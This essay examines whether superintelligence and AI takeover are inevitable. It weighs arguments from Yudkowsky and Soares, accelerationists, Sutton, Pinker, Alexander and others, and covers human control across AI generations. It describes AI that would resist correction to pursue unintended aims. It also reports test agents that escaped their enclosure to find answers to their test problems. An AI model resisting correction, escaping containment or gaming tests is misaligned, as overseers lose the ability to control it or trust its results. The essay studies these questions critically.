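We may well be alone in our galaxy. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) combined the scientific uncertainties about how often life and intelligence arise, and put the probability that the galaxy has no other civilisation at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. Alternatively, machine civilisations might exist but stay in their home systems or be hard to detect.

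Another possibility is that civilisations usually destroy themselves at about our stage. A war that destroyed both the makers and their machines would explain the silence better than a superintelligence that killed its makers, because the superintelligence would survive and could spread through space itself. The silence is therefore weak evidence against the idea that intelligence tends to become postbiological, and weaker still against the idea that a superintelligence would take over from its makers.

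### Could humans stay in control?

People often keep authority over those who know more than they do. A patient who doesn't understand an operation still decides whether to have it, and can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Humans might similarly ask several superintelligences to check each other's advice, if the machines did not collude. Sutton gives one reason they might find it hard to combine. A digital mind that absorbed what another had learned might also absorb viruses or hidden goals, so it would have to be wary of outside knowledge.

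Human control would be easiest where checking an answer is much simpler than finding it. A short computer program can verify a formal mathematical proof that no human could have discovered. Nobody has a comparable way to check a thirty-year plan for the economy, and by the time its results are clear it may be too late to choose another. A government that approved every such plan because it could not evaluate any would have only nominal control.

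People would also have to keep control through each new generation of AI. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of remaining as obedient as the one before, and nobody could correct a failure, the chance of still having obedient AI would fall with every generation. A 14-day waiting period between generations would allow at most 26 in a year, after which the chance would be 77 per cent. A 60-day period would allow at most six, after which it would be 94 per cent. A longer wait would also give people more time to find and fix mistakes.

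People don't always agree on how close a danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic did not believe. Anthropic could still decide whether to release these models, as OpenAI could when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the AI that both companies controlled was not yet much more capable than people.

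People could also try to keep up by enhancing their own minds. If that worked, their descendants might remain in charge, but Sutton's conclusion would still be true, because he counts augmented humans as successors. He would be wrong only if recognisably human people kept control of machines far more intelligent than themselves, or never built them.

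## What do doomers and techno-optimists each hold to be inevitable?

Sutton expects machines or augmented people to take over and welcomes it, while others expect the same thing and are appalled. Journalists usually sort them by this reaction. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. A techno-optimist expects technology, on balance, to make the future much better. An accelerationist is a techno-optimist who wants faster AI development and opposes most limits on it. None of these labels depends on whether the person thinks anyone could change the outcome.

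Some people also fit more than one label. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, used to be an optimist, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then told the comedian Jon Stewart that he believes in the utopia AI companies promise, according to Klein in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan has argued that AGI may already be here, but he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

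### Who expects a transformation

Fisher and Severini classify people by whether they think AI will transform society, rather than by whether they think it will be good or bad. They draw on more than a century of writing about technology to distinguish "transformationalists" from sceptics. Strong transformationalists are certain of the change, and weak ones think it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are worthless or a distraction. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. Under this scheme, Yudkowsky and most of the optimists he argues with are transformationalists.

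Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and be recognised by people, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it. They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of them, and that a strong transformationalist has to be sure of the answers to all three.

That is a good argument against certainty, but forecasts can still fail in ways that teach us something. Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic, has spent decades arguing that the growth Kurzweil calls exponential will level off in an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. (Modis had said that the prediction was only notional.)

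The two men could argue for so long because an S-curve looks almost exponential at first. On a standard S-curve, growth proceeds at the exponential rate multiplied by 1 − x, where x is the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 99 per cent as fast as exponential growth, a difference too small to detect in most data sets, and at the halfway point it is half as fast. Kurzweil also expects each technology to level off and a steeper curve to replace it, so no single slowdown would refute him.

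### "If anyone builds it"

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, all humans will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train an AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its aims into it. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans now buy sweeteners that supply none. An AI might similarly end up pursuing something its makers never intended once it had more options. Almost any such aim would be easier to achieve with the land, energy and materials that people need to live. A superintelligence would also stop people from correcting it, so its makers would have only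 one attempt to get its aims right. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves.

So they hold that extinction is inevitable if superintelligence is built by current methods, but not that superintelligence will inevitably be built. They want a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring and outlaw research towards superintelligence, with military force as the last resort against a country that defied it. Campaigning for this would be pointless if nobody could stop superintelligence from being built.

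Yudkowsky sounded more fatalistic in an April 2022 essay, which proposed that humanity aim for "death with dignity" because he expected that it would not solve the problem or try very hard to. But he was forecasting how people would behave, just as one might forecast that the hundred fishing boats would empty their lake.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from imperfect aims to lethal ones. The philosopher William MacAskill made this objection in a review of the book. An AI that cared about people somewhat, or was cautious about drastic action, might leave everyone alive even though its aims were not exactly what its makers wanted. In a summary that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote in *The Stories We Govern By*, MIRI predicts that "misaligned" superintelligence will try to wipe out humanity. That prediction needs much more support than the book gives it if "misaligned" covers every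 small departure from what people want. If the word covers only dangerous departures, the prediction is nearly true by definition, and MIRI would still need to show that superintelligence would be misaligned in that sense.

Academic writing on the subject is often much less careful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for articles about AI and existential risk. They found 233 records and removed duplicates and irrelevant results, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support and frequent descriptions of AI in human terms. One paper stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies.

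These are fair criticisms of those papers, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to fear death. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate, yet they excluded them because they expected peer review to guarantee better arguments. Their findings are therefore better evidence about the journals than about the strongest case for doom. Their complaint about infrastructure does matter for inevitability, because a paper in which superintelligence simply emerges makes it look unstoppable. Mentioning the chips, the electricity and the few companies involved would show where a government could intervene.

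### Taking superintelligence as given

Many safety researchers at AI companies assume that superintelligence is coming and try to make it go well. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

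Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses such people of wanting everyone to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public stops asking whether to build it and asks only how. This accusation does not fit Coxon, who resigned. It is also mostly about motives, and someone with bad motives can still have a good argument.

The argument for joining the race needs more than the premise that others will go ahead, because joining can increase the danger. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if a certain careful company stays out. If the company joins, it has a one in four chance of finishing first, and its AI would carry a 20 per cent risk. But the extra competition makes the others hurry, which raises their risk to 34 per cent. The total risk is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 34, or 30.5 per cent, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out. If the others'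 risk rose only to 32 per cent, the total would be 29 per cent and joining would have helped. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a company's own staff may not be the best people to estimate them.

### Optimists who are afraid of stopping

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He believes that markets and technology together keep making everyone richer, and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He wants AI development to speed up, with as little regulation as possible.

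Andreessen worries that the spiral will stop, though people often read his manifesto as a statement of destiny. He points out that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and that the country did not build them. So by his own account, a rich society can turn down a technology he considers immensely valuable. Sam Altman is a purer believer in inevitability. Fisher and Severini note that in 2021 he called the coming technological progress "unstoppable".

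Oldenburg and Papyshev compare Andreessen's manifesto with MIRI's problem statement and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI already does. They examine the future each text describes, its social values, its view of science, and how much power it says people have to change course. MIRI's first priority is survival, Andreessen's is growth, and DAIR's is justice for people whom technology has harmed. Oldenburg and Papyshev also claim that all three groups present AI's path as predetermined. By their own account, however, MIRI asks for an "off switch" and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, which suggests that neither sees the path as fixed. They also use only one text per group, which is too few to show how much a group's members disagree.

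Andreessen's most serious argument is that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die every year. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would on average save more people now alive than it let die, even leaving out everyone not yet born. So the argument depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a year of extra work would reduce the danger. Andreessen estimates neither, and treats talk of existential risk as part of a campaign to demoralise society.

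An optimist can oppose delay without any of this. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts that superintelligence could come soon. But it rejects the scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly because the economy in that scenario grows by an average of 100 per cent a year for several years. An economy that doubled every year for five years would be 32 times as large. Such growth is a reason to doubt the scenario's economics, but a treaty could be worth having even if growth under it were ordinary.

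### Does physics favour the machines?

Some accelerationists claim that physics favours their goals. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with essays by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and an anonymous colleague. The essays start from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase. Living things keep themselves in order by taking in concentrated energy and giving off heat, which increases the entropy around them. Verdon infers that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligent civilisations are very good at this, and that people should therefore further this process by speeding up AI. He has no particular attachment to biological life.

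The physics comes from Jeremy England, who published a study of self-replication in 2013 while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England derived a minimum for the entropy that a system must produce when it copies itself. In its simplest form, with entropy measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, it is

ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here g is the rate at which the system makes copies and δ is the rate at which copies fall apart. If something copies itself once an hour and a copy lasts 10,000 hours on average, each copying must produce at least ln(10,000), or about 9.2, units of entropy. Fast growth of durable things therefore unavoidably produces heat.

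Verdon needs the reverse, that a process will happen because it produces a lot of heat. The formula doesn't imply this, because it only sets a minimum for the heat produced by things that do copy themselves. In later work, England and his colleagues compared the chances that a driven system will end up in one state or another. Those chances depend on how much energy the system absorbs and dissipates on the way, but also on the energies of the two states and how easily the system can reach each of them. These factors depend on the details of the system, and nobody has worked them out for a society deciding whether to build data centres.

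The Earth also produces nearly all its entropy without civilisation. It absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the energy away as heat, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or one part in 6,000. A forest fire or a nuclear war would satisfy the second law just as well as a thriving machine civilisation. Even if physics made such a civilisation more likely, it would not follow that people ought to hurry it along, just as the certainty of falling after jumping off a roof gives no one a duty to jump.

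### Welcoming a successor, or working for a good one

Sutton also welcomes this future, but he does not argue from thermodynamics. He told Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars, and from planets to life, and that humans were now starting an age of designed beings. He thinks people should be proud of this and should try to give the new beings good values, as parents do with children. Andreessen insists that the machines will work for us, so two leading optimists disagree about who will be in charge.

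Even if Sutton's four steps made succession certain, they would not make it good. Ageing is also certain, at least for now, and people still spend a great deal to postpone it. Klein imagines that Americans can press a red button that will make China the supreme power for ever, in return for riches, new medicines and leisure. He thinks AI companies are offering a similar bargain, with AI in China's place. Someone might believe every promise and still refuse, because she values a say in her own future. Sutton could reply that people don't feel robbed when their children take over. But parents usually know that their children can be happy and will care about some of the same things, and nobody knows either about a superintelligence.

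The philosopher John Danaher defends a much more modest techno-optimism. In a 2022 article he defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad, and concluded that strong versions are hard to defend. He accepts a version in which people can bring this about if they work together and build the right institutions. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how civilisation can enjoy the benefits of science while supplying enough safety. Because Danaher thinks a good future depends on effort, he has a reason to act that someone who believes it is destined lacks. But people's ability to build the right institutions is poor evidence that they will do so before superintelligence arrives.

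### Sceptics of both camps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, because firms and public bodies are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They reject technological determinism and think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, security and liability. They recommend making society more resilient and oppose drastic limits on who may have AI, because they think such limits would concentrate power.

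Since then, AI has progressed faster in the laboratory than in offices. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Faster, Please! that the frontier is advancing extremely fast, but that he sympathises with economists about how long companies will need to use it well. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on deployment. Systems that can cause harm before anyone deploys them are a harder case for them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so slow adoption by other companies did not protect it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped those agents. That may be true, but it is less certain that security would stop much more capable ones.

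Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models string together likely words without understanding any of them, and that boosters and doomers spread the same exaggeration. Prospect also describes both groups as proclaiming the technology's awesome power, and quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. She is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on the future of civilisation. But a system can do damage, for example in a cyberattack, without understanding anything in her sense.

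Unsupported confidence also appears on this side of the debate. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", Common Dreams reports. Taken literally, this means that superintelligence will inevitably not arrive, a claim that needs as much proof as the claim that it inevitably will. An essay in Persuasion at least offers an argument, that computers have long helped to write their own programs and that nearly every process of improvement reaches an equilibrium. The second point is probably correct, but a process can level off far above human ability.

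| Position | What will happen | On what condition | What it recommends | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's | An enforced worldwide ban | Imperfect aims need not be lethal |
| Safety researchers who take superintelligence as given | Superintelligence arrives, for good or ill | Rivals will build it anyway | Safety research at the frontier | Joining may speed up the race and add to the danger |
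| Andreessen | Growing abundance | Markets stay free and people keep building | Faster development, little regulation | He does not weigh the risk of catastrophe |
| Effective accelerationism | Ever larger and more intelligent civilisations | The laws of physics, supposedly | Acceleration | England's result sets a cost for growth and does not cause it |
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans take over | His four premises | Acceptance and preparation | What is certain may still be bad |
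| Danaher | Good can prevail over bad | People build the right institutions | Collective effort | Institutions may be too slow |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Adoption stays slow and control holds | Resilience and ordinary regulation | Dangerous systems may not wait for adoption |
| Bender | More hype and present-day harm | People keep believing the industry | Scrutiny, and refusal of harmful systems | Harm does not require understanding |

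### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and replied with an open letter in the magazine Quillette. Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent. He wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Pinker thinks talk of doom exaggerates the danger and distracts from bioterrorism, cyberattacks and badly controlled AI agents. He recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight, liability and human control to deal with those threats.

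Much of their disagreement concerns whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* reproduces an earlier exchange in which Pinker compared general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine may well also have a good sound system, but nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating from the ratings.

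Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical. He cites a finding that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also recalls a 2017 spoof that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because some things are tall and others wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason to expect this just below the human level.

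Alexander makes the stronger case. Pinker doubted in 2023 that language models would improve exponentially, and he now admits that he underestimated them. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because it shows only that abilities have risen together so far, and one of them could still reach its own ceiling. But Pinker's car analogy is similarly limited, because a manufacturer who spends ten times as much can usually improve the engine and the sound system together without a general theory of vehicles.

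Pinker's second objection is that doomers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to some animals, but engineers need not give it to machines. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI doesn't need this desire to seek power if power is useful for its goals. This too is a factual question that experiments can help answer. In Mounk's account of the Hugging Face incident, the agents left their enclosure to look for answers to their test problems. They broke rules in pursuit of an ordinary goal, which counts against Pinker, but searching for answers is far less extreme than seizing control of the world.

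The two men have similar values. Both want humans to survive and stay in charge, and neither says that superintelligence is bound to come. They might still differ over how to treat a small risk. A policy that removed a tenth of Alexander's 20 per cent would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. For a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 per cent, the same policy would lower it by one in 10,000, which would still save 800,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. Whether to spend heavily on such an unlikely disaster when people are dying of known causes is partly a question of values. Pinker has called it a "dubious allocation of intellectual capital". Both men's values conflict more deeply with those of Sutton, who would not count the loss of human control as a disaster.

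### Wang's objection to his own industry

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, posted an essay on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving". In it he complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026), the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

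Wang says both that superintelligence is arriving and that the path is not inevitable. These claims are consistent if he means that superintelligence will come unless companies change what they are doing. He may instead mean that superintelligence will exist either way and only the handover is avoidable. It is unclear from his posts which he means. Elon Musk's response to the same events leaves less room for choice, since he announced that superintelligence "has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

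Both men were reacting to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. The proof has passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang reasons that AI will soon automate AI research because such research is less demanding than the proof. That assumes a single scale of difficulty, which Pinker denies. An AI researcher has to run experiments, while a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

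The statistician Will Fithian agreed with most of the essay but noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in, Common Dreams reports. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China. Wang did point to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model, and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers instead of on AI that improves itself. A laboratory that did this would probably slow down, but it could still use the remaining computing power to work towards superintelligence.

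## Can belief in inevitability bring about what it predicts?

Wang complained that people in his industry take superintelligence for granted and ask only how to build it safely. If he is right, superintelligence might arrive partly because enough people were sure it would.

### A bank, a comet and a warning

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank that fails in 1932 because of a rumour. Depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, and the rumour comes true because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

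People's expectations about AI affect whether anyone pays for a huge training run, but not whether the resulting machine can reason.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, identifies such a prophecy by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well, and the pupil does. If the pupil would have done badly under a teacher who thought her mediocre, the expectation helped to cause her success. If she would have done well anyway, the teacher had simply noticed her talent. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must be wrong about the cause. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

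The evidence for self-fulfilling prophecies is weaker than their fame suggests. Biggs found little sign that bank runs in the 1930s often ruined solvent banks, because large depositors knew which banks were sound. In some experiments, researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 per cent of those pupils then scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect is real but modest, and outside experiments teachers' expectations are usually accurate.

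To apply the test to AI, we must separate the belief that AGI would be profitable from the belief that it is inevitable. Investors who no longer thought AGI was inevitable but still expected to profit from it would probably keep investing. A firm that is sure others will build AGI even has a reason to save its money and buy the finished product, unless it wants to be first. So belief in inevitability may influence the builders less than the people who might otherwise stop them, such as legislators, voters and engineers with doubts.

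A prediction can also keep itself from coming true. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. In 1974 two chemists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments eventually phased the chemicals out, so the worst of the damage never happened. Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers is a harder case to judge. It may have encouraged the diplomacy that kept the number low, but his intelligence analysts had expected few new nuclear powers anyway.

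A forecaster can allow for the effect of a published forecast on the outcome. Suppose AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast provoke enough opposition to lower that chance by 6 points. Publishing a forecast of 90 per cent then reduces the true chance to 36 per cent. The only forecast that stays correct once published is about 56 per cent. This assumes that readers think opposition could work. If the forecaster convinces them that it couldn't, they may do nothing, leaving the chance at 90 per cent. A warning that calls a disaster inevitable is therefore much less likely to prevent it than one that says it can be avoided.

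### Ten firms that watch each other

Suppose ten firms could each put $1 billion into AGI. The work needs chip factories, power stations and trained engineers, which no single firm can support, so each investor's return depends on how many firms invest. Each investor gets back $180 million for every firm that invests, including itself.

| Other firms that invest | Return | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
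| 0 | $180 million | −$820 million |
| 4 | $900 million | −$100 million |
| 5 | $1,080 million | +$80 million |
| 9 | $1,800 million | +$800 million |

Each firm will therefore invest only if it expects at least five others to. If all ten invest, each is glad that it did. If none invests, none wants to go first. These are the only two stable outcomes. With six investors, the other four firms see that they would profit by joining. With four, each investor sees only three others and pulls out. With five, the investors want to leave and the rest want to join.

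Now a respected analyst announces that all ten firms will invest. If six of them believe her and invest, the other four will follow. If only four believe her, they will lose money and withdraw. If she had announced that no firm would invest, and the firms had believed her, that forecast would also have come true. So the fact that such a forecast comes true is not evidence that the analyst understood AGI. The firms don't have to be certain, either. A firm that expects the other nine either to all invest or to all stay out should invest if it thinks the chance that they invest is above about 51 per cent.

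But the technology also has to work. If AGI is impossible, the return is zero however many firms invest, and the ten lose $10 billion between them. If it might work, a firm that is certain the other nine will invest should join them only if the chance of success is above 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent. Below that, a firm that knew the odds would do better to stay out, so the analyst's announcement could not keep all ten investing. The announcement would also make no difference if each firm could profit alone, because all ten would then invest anyway. Barnett and colleagues believe something close to this about AI, since they expect economic incentives to be enough.

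Investors can take a while to discover that something doesn't work. In Boston in 1920, Charles Ponzi promised a 50 per cent profit in 45 days from trading postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. As Biggs recounts, he paid early investors with later investors' money, and the early investors told their friends. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Their belief that the scheme paid well was true as long as new money came in. Rising share prices can likewise make investors in AI feel that events have proved them right, although the prices reflect only what other investors expect. Unlike Ponzi, AI companies have products that people use and pay for.

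The effect of expectations can also fade. Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the popularity ranking on a music website, so that visitors thought the least popular songs were the most popular. Downloads of those songs rose, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up the ranking. Similarly, confident predictions could attract money to a poor approach to AI until a better one overtakes it.

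### What researchers have found in the talk about AI

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings, sorting passages by theme. She found three themes that industry witnesses kept returning to and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it for the sake of American values.

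Inevitability was sometimes only implied. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI could either give society time to get used to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

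Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to this view, but the hearings can't show that, since he might have reached it by counting votes. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and he said it two hearings before William Dally of NVIDIA used the same image, so in this case the senator did not get it from that witness. Such language also came from outside industry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach worked alone and did not compare these hearings with hearings on other technologies. She shows that witnesses and senators talked in similar ways, but not that the talk changed a decision.

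She also sees a contradiction in witnesses who call AI inevitable but warn that regulation could hold it back. The two claims can be consistent, since a witness could believe that AI will come whatever Congress does and that strict American laws would only move the work abroad. But someone who says this has conceded that laws can affect who builds AI and when.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett examines two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times longer). He finds the same four moves in both. Each writer distances himself from hype or admits a difficulty before making sweeping predictions, places AGI at the end of a long historical progression, mentions risks without letting them change the conclusion, and describes a future that seems to need his company. Altman, for example,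 reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".

Barkett's case is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. He claims that both essays present AGI as historically inevitable, but the passage where Amodei uses "inevitably" is about humanity's progress towards democracy and the rule of law. Barkett also suggests that the position of these companies pushes their leaders to write this way, but two essays are too few to show that. He acknowledges that his method cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone, and he does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

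*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the boldest claims about effects. It argues that AGI is the subject of "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time. Because the time is vague, nobody can check the promise and investors stay interested, whereas ordinary hype is about a product expected soon and fades if the product disappoints. Drawing on statements by AI leaders, the paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise, including what AGI is, when it will come, and how it will make money. It notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 although there was no agreed definition of AGI.

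The paper is theoretical, gives no rule for selecting the statements and does not measure their effect on investors, who may have been paying for ChatGPT's growth rather than for a distant AGI. It also treats AGI as a fiction on the grounds that AGI is "not technically feasible", which is one of the main points in dispute. Some of the promises can be checked. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, a date that is now close. The paper also reverses the order of two events that it says set off worldwide coverage of AI's dangers. It dates the open letter calling for a pause to six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but the letter came out that March.

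All three studies are evidence about how people talk. To find an effect on decisions, researchers would have to measure the belief first and the decision later. Biggs describes a study of Michigan schools that did this, using teachers' expectations to predict pupils' later results after allowing for their earlier results. Researchers could ask legislators each year how likely they think AGI is regardless of what governments do, and test whether the answers predict later votes after allowing for earlier votes. They could also show some voters an article that calls AI inevitable and others an article that calls it a choice, then compare the two groups' support for regulation.

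### Talk of a race

One of Merton's examples is a war that two countries believe to be inevitable. Each arms in self-defence, sees the other's weapons as a threat, and arms further, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race could do similar damage, even before a race exists. People who believe in the race may neglect safety and see cooperation as weakness, and so help to start it. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead, but did not measure how much the talk had changed anyone's behaviour.

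Belief in inevitability can plausibly bring about what it predicts, because in a race between two countries, each has more reason to build a technology if it expects the other to. The atomic bomb is a precedent. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one, and their fear helped to persuade the United States to start its own project. Germany never came close. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, while nearly all his colleagues stayed. The prediction about Germany was false, but it helped to make true the broader prediction that somebody would soon have the bomb.

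Such talk can also be accurate. American and Chinese companies do compete, and an American official who says so may only be describing what he sees. But the German case shows that a government should check how far ahead its rival is before it starts to race, and check again later.

### Have the doomers helped to build AI?

Warnings about AI may have had the opposite of their intended effect. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The companies' histories offer some support for this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to create. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because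 he feared what Google might do with AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues more generally that fear, like hope, keeps attention and money flowing to AGI. On this account, warnings of catastrophe make AGI seem urgent, let the leaders of AI companies appear as ethical guardians of the future, and open up new business opportunities. This may be true of some investors, but the paper gives no evidence that any of them invested because of such warnings. Altman's remark is first-hand testimony, but he may have made it partly to tease a critic. Even if he was right about OpenAI, the falling cost of computing might have led others to do the same work a few years later. The warnings also led some people to oppose AI, including some who now campaign for a treaty. Nobody has measured whether the warnings have sped AI up or slowed it down overall.

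### Does it matter who is speaking?

Many of the people who call AI inevitable would profit if others believed them. A company that seems certain to succeed can raise money more easily, and a legislator who thinks regulation is futile will not write any. That is a good reason to check what these people say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Concluding that they are would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it.

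A speaker's interest affects how much we can learn from the mere fact that he made a claim. Suppose you think a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and a chief executive would assert it with 90 per cent probability if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Hearing him assert it should raise your estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If he were equally likely to assert it either way, your estimate should stay at 50 per cent. But if an employee who would lose a fortune by speaking out would assert it with 30 per cent probability if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, hearing her assert it should raise your estimate from 50 to 75 per cent.

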